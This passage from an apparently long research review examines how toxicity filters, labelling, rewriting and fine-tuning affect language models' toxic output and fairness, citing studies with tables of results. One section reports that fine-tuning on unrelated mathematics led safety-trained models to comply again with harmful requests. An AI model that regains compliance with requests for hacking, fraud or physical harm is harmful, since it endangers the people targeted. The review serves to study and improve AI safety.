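A classifier can make similar mistakes without any list if, like Perspective, it learns to associate identity words with abuse. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for the association. Abuse often mentions minorities because it targets them, and the people who label comments are often unfamiliar with African-American English and mistake harmless uses of it for abuse.

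Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training comments are toxic, and the word "gay" appears in 50 of the toxic comments and 45 of the harmless ones. More than half of the comments with the word are toxic, compared with a tenth of all comments, so a classifier can reduce its total errors by treating the word as evidence of toxicity.

In this invented example, the word multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by ten. A harmless web page that would otherwise score 0.02 would score about 0.17 if it contained the word and the classifier gave the word its full weight. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would keep the page, but one with a threshold of 0.1 would remove it. Strict filters are therefore much more likely to make this error than lenient ones. A language model trained on the filtered data sees fewer ordinary sentences about gay people and becomes worse at predicting them.

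Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with four methods for detoxifying an already trained GPT-2 model, including fine-tuning on non-toxic comments. None of the methods filtered pre-training data, but all four relied on the same labelled comments. They compared the two dialects using pairs of tweets with the same meaning, so differences in topic can't explain the results.

One of the methods, which steers the model's internal activations, multiplied perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Strengthening another method raised the ratio of perplexity on African-American English to perplexity on white-aligned English from about 3 to almost 400. The strongest setting is extreme, but the increase is consistent with the account above.

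Human judges compared the treated models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each variety of English. All the treated models were less toxic than GPT-2. After prompts in African-American English, they wrote less well than after equivalent prompts in the other variety, and they were especially likely to change the subject.

More accurate labels should reduce the problem. Annotators could learn more about the dialects they judge, and researchers could collect more harmless examples that mention minorities, as Jigsaw did with only partial success. Both cost money. Xu and colleagues noted that the available techniques for training a fair classifier on biased labels were still far from perfect.

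### What different filters remove

The size of the effect depends heavily on the filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl from 2024. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people they could identify in Wikidata, a public database. They grouped these people by gender and by origin, either Western or post-colonial. The post-colonial group included minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

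| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase, a list of hateful terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
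| Quality, judged by likeness to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, judged by likeness to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers consistently penalise women. The relative differences are large for some filters, but the absolute differences are small. By the table's figures, the C4 blocklist lowers women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The Perspective results show almost no difference, though the threshold of 0.8 was far more lenient than any Welbl and colleagues used.

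Some of the gap also comes from the filters removing text they were meant to remove. Among Western women, pornographic actor was the occupation with the most removed mentions, though it was not among the most common in the unfiltered text. Other removals were mistakes. The phrase "married to" was one of the five most frequent matches for the HateBase list.

The quality filters had a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. The filter that used OpenWebText as its model of good writing raised women's share of mentions to 24.7%. But it kept 69% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful, compared with 55% of all sentences, so the increase did not come from removing abuse of women.

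*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports wider gaps. It audits four data filters, including the C4 blocklist, and three programs that block a model's output. The C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. It also flagged 99.3% of sentences about Central Americans.

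However, these are percentages of sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't measure how often the filters remove mentions of each group. Suppose that filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group, all because of the blocklist, and 100 of 1,000 about another, 50 of them because of the blocklist. The blocklist's rate in the audit would be 100% for the first group and 50% for the second, even though it removed five times as many sentences about the second. The figures may still reflect a real bias, but a fair comparison would have to include every mention of each group, whether or not a filter flagged it.

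The audit also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences, and they would have kept 88.5% of those that a data filter had flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the programs disagreed, so this figure is not an error rate for ordinary web text. The students wanted to keep a sentence about examining warts, which one classifier had flagged, because people with the condition might need the information. A more accurate classifier wouldn't settle whether to remove advertisements for sex work. The students' notes included reasons on both sides, since removal would make sex workers less visible but keeping the advertisements would present sex workers as commodities.

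Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish how often their filters flag text about different groups. This would take few resources compared with pre-training, and it would let others spot uneven flagging before anyone trains a model on the filtered data.

### The compute argument against filtering

Even a perfectly fair filter leaves less text, and Mohri and colleagues argue that this eventually makes filtering a mistake. They define the value of a dataset D as the lowest loss that any model can reach by training on it, whatever the cost:

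L*(D) = min over M and N of ℓ(D, M, N)

Here M is the number of parameters, N is the number of training steps, and ℓ is the loss on separate test text. The study took random samples of Common Crawl, applied common filters to them, and trained models of many sizes for different lengths of time. In the main comparison, the unfiltered sample had 670 million tokens. The five filters selected English text, removed repetitive pages, or selected for quality in other ways. They kept between 2% and 50% of the tokens.

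Most of the filters helped the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters, however long it was trained. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than every filtered version. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to learn from poor text without it interfering with the rest. In one test, they added documents whose words were in random order, and a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with many of these documents than without them.

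The computing power needed for unfiltered text to become the better choice grows quickly with the size of the collection. For a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that this would happen at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. They approximate the number of operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so with four passes through the collection, 10³⁰ operations would correspond to a model of about 170 trillion parameters, a thousand times as many as GPT-3. The estimate also extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times as large. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important for developers with less computing power.

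The study provides little evidence about filtering for toxicity. None of the five filters is primarily a toxicity filter, although the original version of one, RefinedWeb, also excluded blocklisted websites. Mohri and colleagues judged the models by their loss on C4, educational web pages and machine-written text, and by standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. These evaluations don't measure how often a model produces toxic text. A lower loss on web pages is not evidence of safer output, since it may partly reflect better prediction of the insults on those pages.

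The argument is most relevant to strict toxicity filters, such as the one that removed 78% of C4. The offensive-text filters that developers have described usually remove 5% or less, while even the mildest filter in this study removed about half the tokens. When Longpre and colleagues removed the most toxic 5% of C4, question-answering scores fell by 0.7%, which could be due to chance.

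## Is a model easier to control if it has seen toxic text?

Developers rarely release a base model without post-training, and post-training might work less well if strict filtering has made the model worse at recognising abuse. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, therefore argue that developers should judge training data by how toxic a model is after post-training. In their experiments, models trained on some toxic text were at first more toxic than a model trained on clean text, but less toxic after post-training. Other researchers have kept harmful text in the training data but labelled or rewritten it. The main counter-evidence comes from a 2026 experiment with medical text, in which a model learned to refuse questions about a subject that filtering had removed from its training data.

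### Why a rare concept might be hard to control

At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and activations further in that direction indicate more of the concept. Steering uses this direction to shift the activations away from an unwanted concept while the model generates text.

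A model has more concepts to represent than its activations have dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, unrelated concepts must then share directions. Li and colleagues suggest that this affects rare concepts most. If a model has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap with the directions of common, harmless concepts, and steering the model away from toxicity would then disturb those concepts too.

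They call this overlap entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction of concept i, with length 1, then its entanglement is:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another. Shifting the activations by a distance s along vᵢ also moves them by s(vᵢ · vⱼ) along vⱼ. With an entanglement of 0.8, steering one concept moves at least one other concept by 80% as much.

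Some overlap is unavoidable. If a model represents N concepts in M dimensions, and N is greater than M, the largest entanglement is at least:

√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

Li and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny model with four dimensions, which learned 12 artificial patterns. The formula gives a minimum entanglement of 0.43 for this case. They made four patterns rarer than the others and trained the model ten times on each mixture. The rare patterns were more entangled than the common ones, but as they became more frequent, their entanglement fell towards the average of the others, about 0.8.

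The result fits the hypothesis, but it also suggests a possible drawback. The model's representation space is limited, so giving one concept a more separate direction can push other concepts closer together.

### Adding 4chan posts to clean text

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean text, taken from C4, constant and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of each mixture, so the total size ranged from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. The researchers trained two models on each mixture.

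They then looked for a representation of toxicity inside the models. They used 8,960 statements about minority groups from ToxiGen that people had rated for toxicity. For each statement, they recorded the activations of each model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts the human rating from that head's activations.

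Probes on the model trained on 25% 4chan text were only about one percentage point more accurate on average than probes on the clean model, but more heads in the 25% model reached high accuracy. This matters for steering because the researchers shifted only the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.

Next they applied two common kinds of post-training: ordinary fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. They took 3,000 prompts each from RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen and scored the continuations with the Perspective API on a scale from 0 to 100.

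Before post-training, the model with 10% 4chan text scored 46.08 on RealToxicityPrompts and the clean model scored 31.15. The table shows the scores afterwards.

| Share of 4chan text | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.00 | 39.27 | 29.67 | 38.86 |
| 5% | 26.21 | 38.40 | 19.85 | 33.91 |
| 10% | 25.78 | 37.62 | 13.02 | 27.45 |
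| 15% | 25.81 | 37.45 | 13.19 | 26.88 |
| 20% | 26.39 | 38.20 | 15.97 | 29.34 |

The 10% model was more toxic than the clean model before fine-tuning and slightly less toxic afterwards. After DPO, its score on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half the clean model's. A written instruction to be respectful had a similar effect, lowering the 10% model's score to 24.84 and the clean model's to 31.00.

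The DPO result is the most striking, partly because DPO lowered the clean model's score on RealToxicityPrompts by only 5%, compared with 72% for the 10% model. The preference data was a general collection of rated answers, so it may have contained too little about toxicity to help a model that represents the concept poorly. The training may instead have worked badly on the clean model by chance. This is hard to tell because the scores are reported without error ranges.

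### Steering at equal cost

Steering lowers toxicity but also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so a fair comparison has to account for both. Li and colleagues steered the models at three strengths and measured their loss on OpenWebText.

| Model | Steering | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 31.15 | 41.40 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 24.83 | 36.30 | 2.63 |
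| Clean | Medium | 20.41 | 28.31 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 13.33 | 19.82 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 46.08 | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 20.09 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 14.28 | 8.19 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 7.11 | 2.63 | 3.23 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, the 10% model, which was trained on some toxic text, was clearly easier to control than the clean model. Weak steering brought its score down to 20.09, with a loss of 2.65. The clean model needed medium steering to reach about the same score, 20.41, and its loss rose to 2.72.

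With heavier steering, this advantage on RealToxicityPrompts almost disappeared. Medium steering of the 10% model and strong steering of the clean model gave similar scores (14.28 and 13.33) at similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). The 10% model's lowest score was 7.11, but its loss was then much higher (3.23), so this score is not comparable with the clean model's 13.33. At that loss, the 10% model gave the correct next token about 46% less probability on average than without steering.

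The advantage is much larger on ToxiGen. The 10% model was less toxic after weak steering than the clean model was after strong steering, and its loss was far lower. But Li and colleagues also trained their probes on ToxiGen, and the dataset's hostile statements about minorities probably resemble many 4chan posts. The results on RealToxicityPrompts are therefore the better guide to how far the benefit extends.

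A clearer concept of toxicity, the proposed explanation, can't be the only thing that makes a model easier to control. The models became steadily better at identifying toxic statements as the share of 4chan text increased, but steering worked best at 10%. Above that, toxicity after steering rose again, although it stayed below the clean model's.

The 4chan posts differ from C4 in more than toxicity. They are short, informal messages from a single forum, and adding them gave the 10% model about two billion extra tokens of training text. Li and colleagues did not train a model on a similar amount of polite forum discussion, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the toxicity.

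It is also unclear how the best share of toxic text would change for larger models. If toxicity is hard to control because it is rare, the absolute amount of toxic text might matter more than its share. At the rate of hate and violence that Mendu and colleagues found in Common Crawl, a collection of 7 trillion tokens would contain about 14 billion toxic tokens, roughly six times as many as the 10% model was trained on. Even if Li and colleagues are right, a developer with that much data may have no reason to add toxic text, but might have a reason to avoid very strict filters.

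### Labelling toxic text

A developer can also keep toxic text and label it as toxic. The model still learns from the text, but it learns to expect toxic language after one label and not after another. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia tested this on models with up to 8.3 billion parameters (*Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, 2023).

The researchers divided their training text into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. About 4% scored 0.5 or more, and they began most of these with a sentence labelling the text as toxic. They began most samples that scored below 0.1 with a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." Nearly two-thirds of all samples had no label. For comparison, they also trained models on filtered data, replacing the toxic samples with non-toxic ones to keep the amount of text the same.

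The table gives toxicity probability on the full set of RealToxicityPrompts.

| Parameters | Untreated | Filtered | Labelled, no label in prompt | Labelled, non-toxic label in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 8.3 billion | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Most of the benefit depended on putting the non-toxic label in the prompt. Without the label, the labelled models were more toxic than the filtered ones at every size. A company that runs its own service can add the label to every prompt without showing it to users, but anyone who downloads the model can leave it out. Prabhumoye and colleagues also acknowledge that the opposite label would make the model produce toxic text.

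These labels worked much better than CTRL's code for Wikipedia, probably because they describe a text's toxicity directly instead of its source. In training, the non-toxic label appeared only before samples that scored below 0.1.

The filtered models are useful evidence on their own because few researchers have tested toxicity filtering on a model as large as 8.3 billion parameters. Replacing about 4% of the text lowered toxicity probability by 20% in that model and by about 16% in the two smaller ones. Filtering was therefore at least as effective at the largest size, though the filter was lenient. In a further test on a model with 357 million parameters, filtering at a threshold of 0.35 lowered toxicity probability from 0.36 to 0.23. Prabhumoye and colleagues did not compare labels with filters that remove a third or more of the collection.

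Their results provide little support for the claim that models need toxic text to recognise toxicity. When the 8.3-billion-parameter models had to identify offensive posts after seeing 32 examples, the filtered model had an average AUC of 0.61, almost the same as the labelled model's 0.62, and the untreated model scored 0.55. The smaller models mostly scored close to 0.5, the level expected by chance. Filtering might do more harm when it shrinks the collection or removes far more text, as in the experiments of Longpre and colleagues.

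Li and colleagues included both of Nvidia's labelling methods in their own comparison and found them much less effective. On RealToxicityPrompts, labelling with sentences lowered the score from 31.15 to 30.09, and labelling with numbers lowered it to 28.32. However, they describe the numerical method as labelling each text with its exact Perspective score. Prabhumoye and colleagues had used just two numbers, one for toxic text and one for non-toxic text, and found that exact scores worked far worse, reducing toxicity probability by 7% instead of 36%. That difference doesn't explain the poor result for sentence labels, but the model may have had too few toxic examples to learn from if Li and colleagues labelled only C4.

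### Labels from the start or at the end

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled individual sentences instead of long samples. Detoxify scored every sentence in 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile, and the software put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one. For sentences x₁, x₂ and so on, with markers c₁, c₂ and so on, the model learned to maximise:

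log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …)

The researchers started the model with the "good" marker to generate text. They used models with only 124 million parameters and generated 4,096 passages from each without any other prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for ordinary pre-training and 0.0011 with markers, about a thirteenth as high. Filtering came second among the methods that performed well on both toxicity and general ability, but it lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, where the model with markers scored slightly higher than the ordinary one. The researchers used Detoxify both to assign the markers and to grade the output, a weakness this experiment shares with *IF-GUIDE*.

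Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the markers could be introduced later in pre-training. They trained models without markers on half or nine-tenths of the text, then added markers for the rest. Both models ended up more toxic than the one with markers throughout, and the model that got them later did worse. This is consistent with the argument that early training matters, but a model that gets markers later also sees fewer of them, and the researchers link the result to the quantity of feedback. They also note that Google had good results for its PaLM 2 model with markers on only a fraction of the pre-training text.

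### Rewriting harmful text

Maini and colleagues proposed a more elaborate treatment, which keeps the information in harmful text but changes how it is presented. They rated web documents for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, then used Meta's Llama 3.1 to rewrite those rated 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the harm. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism.

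They turned documents rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses. They then turned the dialogues into educational articles about the ethics of such requests. The rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens.

They also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful passages. The tag enables a decoding method called SafeBeam, which keeps several candidate continuations at once. After each new token, SafeBeam computes how likely the tag is to come next in each candidate, discards the half with the highest probabilities, and keeps the most fluent of the rest.

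Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled. After the same kind of safety training, every model refused nearly all the requests. But when the researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, some models began to comply again. The table shows the rates after this fine-tuning.

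| Text used in pre-training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only documents rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Documents rated 0 and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The above and refusals | 25.1% |
| The above and moral education | 20.0% |
| The above and warning tags | About 8% |

Training only on the safest documents made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. But the difference was only five points and may partly reflect chance variation between training runs. The "original" text was also mostly educational web pages, which probably contained much less abuse than ordinary web text.

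The larger improvements came from replacing the harmful originals with rewritten text, refusals and moral education. The fall from 43.8% to 20.0% therefore does not show that a model has to be trained on abuse in its original wording. Training on text about harmful behaviour, in a context that makes the harm clear, may be enough. The refusals also resemble the responses that score well on the test, so part of the gain may come from extra training in refusing.

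The warning tags worked much better when added during pre-training than afterwards. When the researchers added them only during post-training, the attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning was about 30%. As with Korbak and colleagues' markers, pre-training also involved far more labelled text.

None of this noticeably reduced general ability. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 42.8% for the model trained on the original text and 42.9% for the one trained on all the rewritten material. But the safety tests used requests for help with things like hacking, fraud and physical harm, as well as harassment. A model can reliably refuse such requests and still continue an angry paragraph with an insult, so the attack success rates are only indirect evidence about toxicity.

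### When to introduce the safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that whether it is best to introduce rewritten and labelled text from the very beginning depends on how the model generates its answers. They used Maini and colleagues' data and model size, and trained each of four models on 600 billion tokens. One model was given the rewritten and labelled text from the start. Two were trained on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, and the fourth was trained on only safe text throughout.

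With ordinary sampling, the base models that started receiving safety data after 20% or 60% of training complied least often with harmful requests, and the model trained only on safe text complied most often. After fine-tuning on mathematics, introducing the safety data around 20% of the way through training worked best. With SafeBeam, introducing it from the beginning worked best, presumably because the model had longer to learn which text the warning tag goes with.

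Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning ordinary language and facts before it learns about safety, but they did not test this explanation. Models that started safety training later also saw less safety data, but the amount alone can't explain the results, since more safety data did not always make a model safer. The researchers repeated the sampling of answers five times, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated pre-training.

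They also trained probes to separate safe from harmful text. The probes worked best on models that had received the safety data, and especially the warning tags, from the start. Those models were the safest with SafeBeam but not with ordinary sampling. This matters for Li and colleagues' argument because a model can clearly distinguish safe from harmful text internally without using that distinction in its answers. Steering and SafeBeam use the distinction directly, so they may benefit more from early exposure than other methods do.

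The poor result for the safe-only model agrees with *Safety Pretraining* but does not independently confirm it, because the two studies share several researchers, the data and most of the tests.

### Removing words instead of documents

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a model can be controlled on a subject that was mostly absent from its training data. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping related knowledge such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because models of the size they could train, up to 1.8 billion parameters, would have learned little about those subjects even without filtering.

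Their classifier judged each token in context, so it could, for example, mark only the medical words in a document about sweet potatoes that also mentions hepatitis vaccines. The researchers did not train the model to predict the marked tokens. In one method they left these tokens in the text, and in the other they replaced them with a placeholder so the model never saw them.

Replacing tokens removed far more medical knowledge than deleting whole documents. An unfiltered model would have needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with replaced tokens, and about one-thirtieth to match the largest model trained with deleted documents.

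Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary requests. The model with replaced tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model that had seen the medical tokens without learning to predict them refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. So a model doesn't always need to learn a subject to recognise when it should refuse to discuss it.

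Toxic text resembles medical text in some ways. Both can appear in otherwise harmless documents, and a filter that worked on single tokens could remove an insult from a novel and keep the rest. In both cases, developers want to control a model's behaviour without teaching it the unwanted material.

But Rathi and Radford give a reason to expect a different result for toxicity. They suggest that their model only had to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Medical text has a distinctive vocabulary, so medical questions are easy to recognise by their unfamiliar terms. Abuse, however, often consists of ordinary words. For example, "vermin" appears in advice on pest control, and a model trained on such advice can apply the word to people without having seen it used that way.

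A further test supports this explanation. The researchers trained probes to distinguish text about neurology from text about infectious disease, two subjects that the filter had removed. The probes did worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one, although they could still separate medical from non-medical text. Avoiding toxicity requires similarly fine distinctions, because a model should be able to discuss racism without writing racist text. It also has to avoid toxic output on every subject, whereas refusing medical questions only requires recognising the subject of the question.

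In the medical experiment, one model was trained on text from which whole documents had been removed. After the same refusal training, it refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. For this kind of filter, the result agrees with Li and colleagues that removing a subject can make a model harder to control.

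## How does fine-tuning on curated data reduce toxic output?

Developers can fine-tune a trained model on a large set of ordinary documents that a toxicity classifier rates as clean, or on a curated dataset of example answers, sometimes fewer than a hundred. Fine-tuning on clean documents makes toxic continuations less common, but many remain. Fine-tuning on example answers takes far less text and clearly changes how a model responds to sensitive questions, though researchers have seldom tested it on hostile prompts like those in RealToxicityPrompts.

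### More training on clean documents

Continued pre-training on non-toxic text uses the same loss as ordinary pre-training and changes only the documents. Training on a document makes its wording more likely. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, other wording, including insults, becomes less likely. But non-toxic documents contain few hostile openings, so the model is rarely trained to continue one politely.

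Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 clean documents and also tested several other treatments on it. The table gives toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic.

| Treatment of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Further training on clean documents | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
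| Further training on documents with toxicity labels | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Banning listed words during generation | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Raising the probability of non-toxic words | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| PPLM, a form of steering | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

If all prompts in a group are equally likely to produce toxic text, fine-tuning cut the chance that a single continuation is toxic by a factor of about four without a prompt, from 1.6% to 0.4%. With a prompt, the chance fell by a factor of less than three, from 2.6% to 1.0% for non-toxic prompts and from 8.1% to 3.5% for toxic ones.

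Labels had little effect in this fine-tuning. They had a much larger effect when Prabhumoye and colleagues used them throughout pre-training, which suggests that a short period of training at the end is too late or too brief for a model to learn what the labels mean.

Only PPLM had lower toxicity scores than fine-tuning on clean documents. It uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations before each token, so each continuation took 14 seconds instead of 0.2. Because PPLM was so slow, Gehman and colleagues sampled only ten continuations per prompt for it, which may have made its scores too low. If the published 0.49 is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in ten, the chance in 25 could be as high as 0.81, which would be worse than the result for fine-tuning on clean documents.

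### Clean text written by the model itself

In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned each model on clean documents it had written itself, rather than on documents from the web. In the most effective version, a model first wrote documents without a prompt. The researchers took the least toxic of these, cut them in half, and used the first halves as prompts for new text. They scored the new text with Perspective and fine-tuned the model on the least toxic 50%.

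The next table compares this with other training data for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The perplexity figures are for ordinary text, and accuracy is the average over nine standard tests.

| Training data | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.90 | 10.18 | 54.3% |
| Online comments that people had labelled non-toxic | 0.53 | 0.90 | 11.51 | 54.6% |
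| 150,000 clean web documents | 0.33 | 0.79 | 10.40 | 54.7% |
| 50,000 clean documents by the model | 0.26 | 0.77 | 11.19 | 54.4% |

Fine-tuning on the model's own text reduced toxicity more than fine-tuning on web documents, and used a third as many documents, though it also raised perplexity more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's own text is efficient because it covers what the model is already likely to write. Web documents include a lot of wording that the model would rarely produce, and training on that wording changes the output less.

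Fine-tuning on the online comments made the model slightly more toxic. Although people had judged the comments non-toxic, their average Perspective toxicity score was much higher than that of the model's own filtered text. A dataset without obvious abuse is evidently not clean enough to reduce toxic output.

Wang and colleagues used Perspective both to choose the training text and to grade the models, so they also asked people to rate the output. For each of 19 versions of the models, they took 300 prompts and collected, for each prompt, the continuation that Perspective scored as most toxic out of 25. Five people rated each continuation. The average human rating and the average Perspective score correlated at 0.97 across the 19 versions. This is good evidence that the ranking of the treatments is right, but weaker evidence about abuse that Perspective misses, because the raters saw only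 the texts with the highest scores.

Perplexity rose by similar amounts on Wikipedia sentences about different groups. The increase was about 9% for both male and female actors, and it ranged from 8.6% for European Americans to 10.3% for Hispanic Americans. By contrast, strict data filtering made Welbl and colleagues' models noticeably worse at predicting sentences about women than about men.

However, filtering before pre-training seems to work better than fine-tuning on toxic prompts. With Welbl and colleagues' mildest filter, which removed 15% of C4, a model of similar size had a toxicity probability of 0.28 on non-toxic prompts and 0.63 on toxic ones. The fine-tuned model scored about the same on non-toxic prompts (0.26) but much higher on toxic ones (0.77). The two studies used different training datasets and probably different versions of Perspective, so only the gap on toxic prompts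 is large enough to be meaningful.

### Larger models change less

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on models with up to 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. The table gives toxicity probability on the full set of RealToxicityPrompts.

| Parameters | Untreated | Clean web documents | Clean documents by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 357 million | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
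| 1.3 billion | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 8.3 billion | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 530 billion | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The models were about equally toxic before fine-tuning, but the same fine-tuning reduced toxicity less in the larger ones. Wang and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect on the largest model in two ways. Doubling the amount of self-written text lowered toxicity probability from 0.43 to 0.41. Making five passes through the original text instead of three lowered it to 0.39, but average accuracy, which was 64.6% before fine-tuning and 62.6% after three passes, fell to 58.8%.

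A better option for the largest model was to leave its original parameters unchanged and train small extra layers, called adapters, between the existing ones. Adapters preserve more of the model's general ability (accuracy was 63.3%), but the toxicity probability was still 0.41, meaning that about four in ten prompts led to at least one toxic continuation.

### PALMS: eighty questions and answers

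A curated dataset can show a model directly how to respond to a loaded question, which clean documents do not do. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, done at OpenAI with GPT-3 models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

The process has seven steps. The developer first chooses sensitive topics, then writes a short position on each. Solaiman and Dennison chose eight topics, including violence, health, injustice, political opinion and terrorism. Their position on injustice, for example, was that the model should oppose harmful stereotypes and prejudice.

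Next, the researchers wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer then wrote answers of 40 to 340 words that fit the positions. To a question about what makes a person beautiful, the writer answered that standards of beauty differ between people, cultures and generations, and that some people care most about faces while others care more about personality or body shape. The writer didn't refuse the question or criticise the person asking.

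Fine-tuning is the fifth step. The loss gave ten times as much weight to the answers as to the questions:

L = 0.1 × L(question) + 1.0 × L(answer)

The model therefore learned mainly to write such answers rather than to ask such questions. Training took very little computation. It updated the 175-billion-parameter model only 40 times, in two passes through 80 examples with four examples per update.

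In the last two steps, the developer evaluates the model and uses its weaknesses to improve the dataset. Solaiman and Dennison did this once. In the final dataset, 10 questions targeted topics the model had handled badly. The other 70 covered subjects such as history, science and government policy, including why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. Most of the dataset therefore demonstrated a calm, factual way of answering rather than a position on a sensitive topic.

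### How GPT-3's answers changed

Solaiman and Dennison tested the models on 40 new questions, five for each topic, and collected three answers to each. Three people rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. The table shows average ratings for the largest model.

| Topic | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
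| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Physical and mental health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Political opinion and destabilisation | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The average over the eight topics rose from 2.88 to 3.92. The smallest gains were on sexual activity and terrorism, two of the topics where a bad answer could do the most harm. Each topic's average comes from only 15 answers, so small differences between topics mean little.

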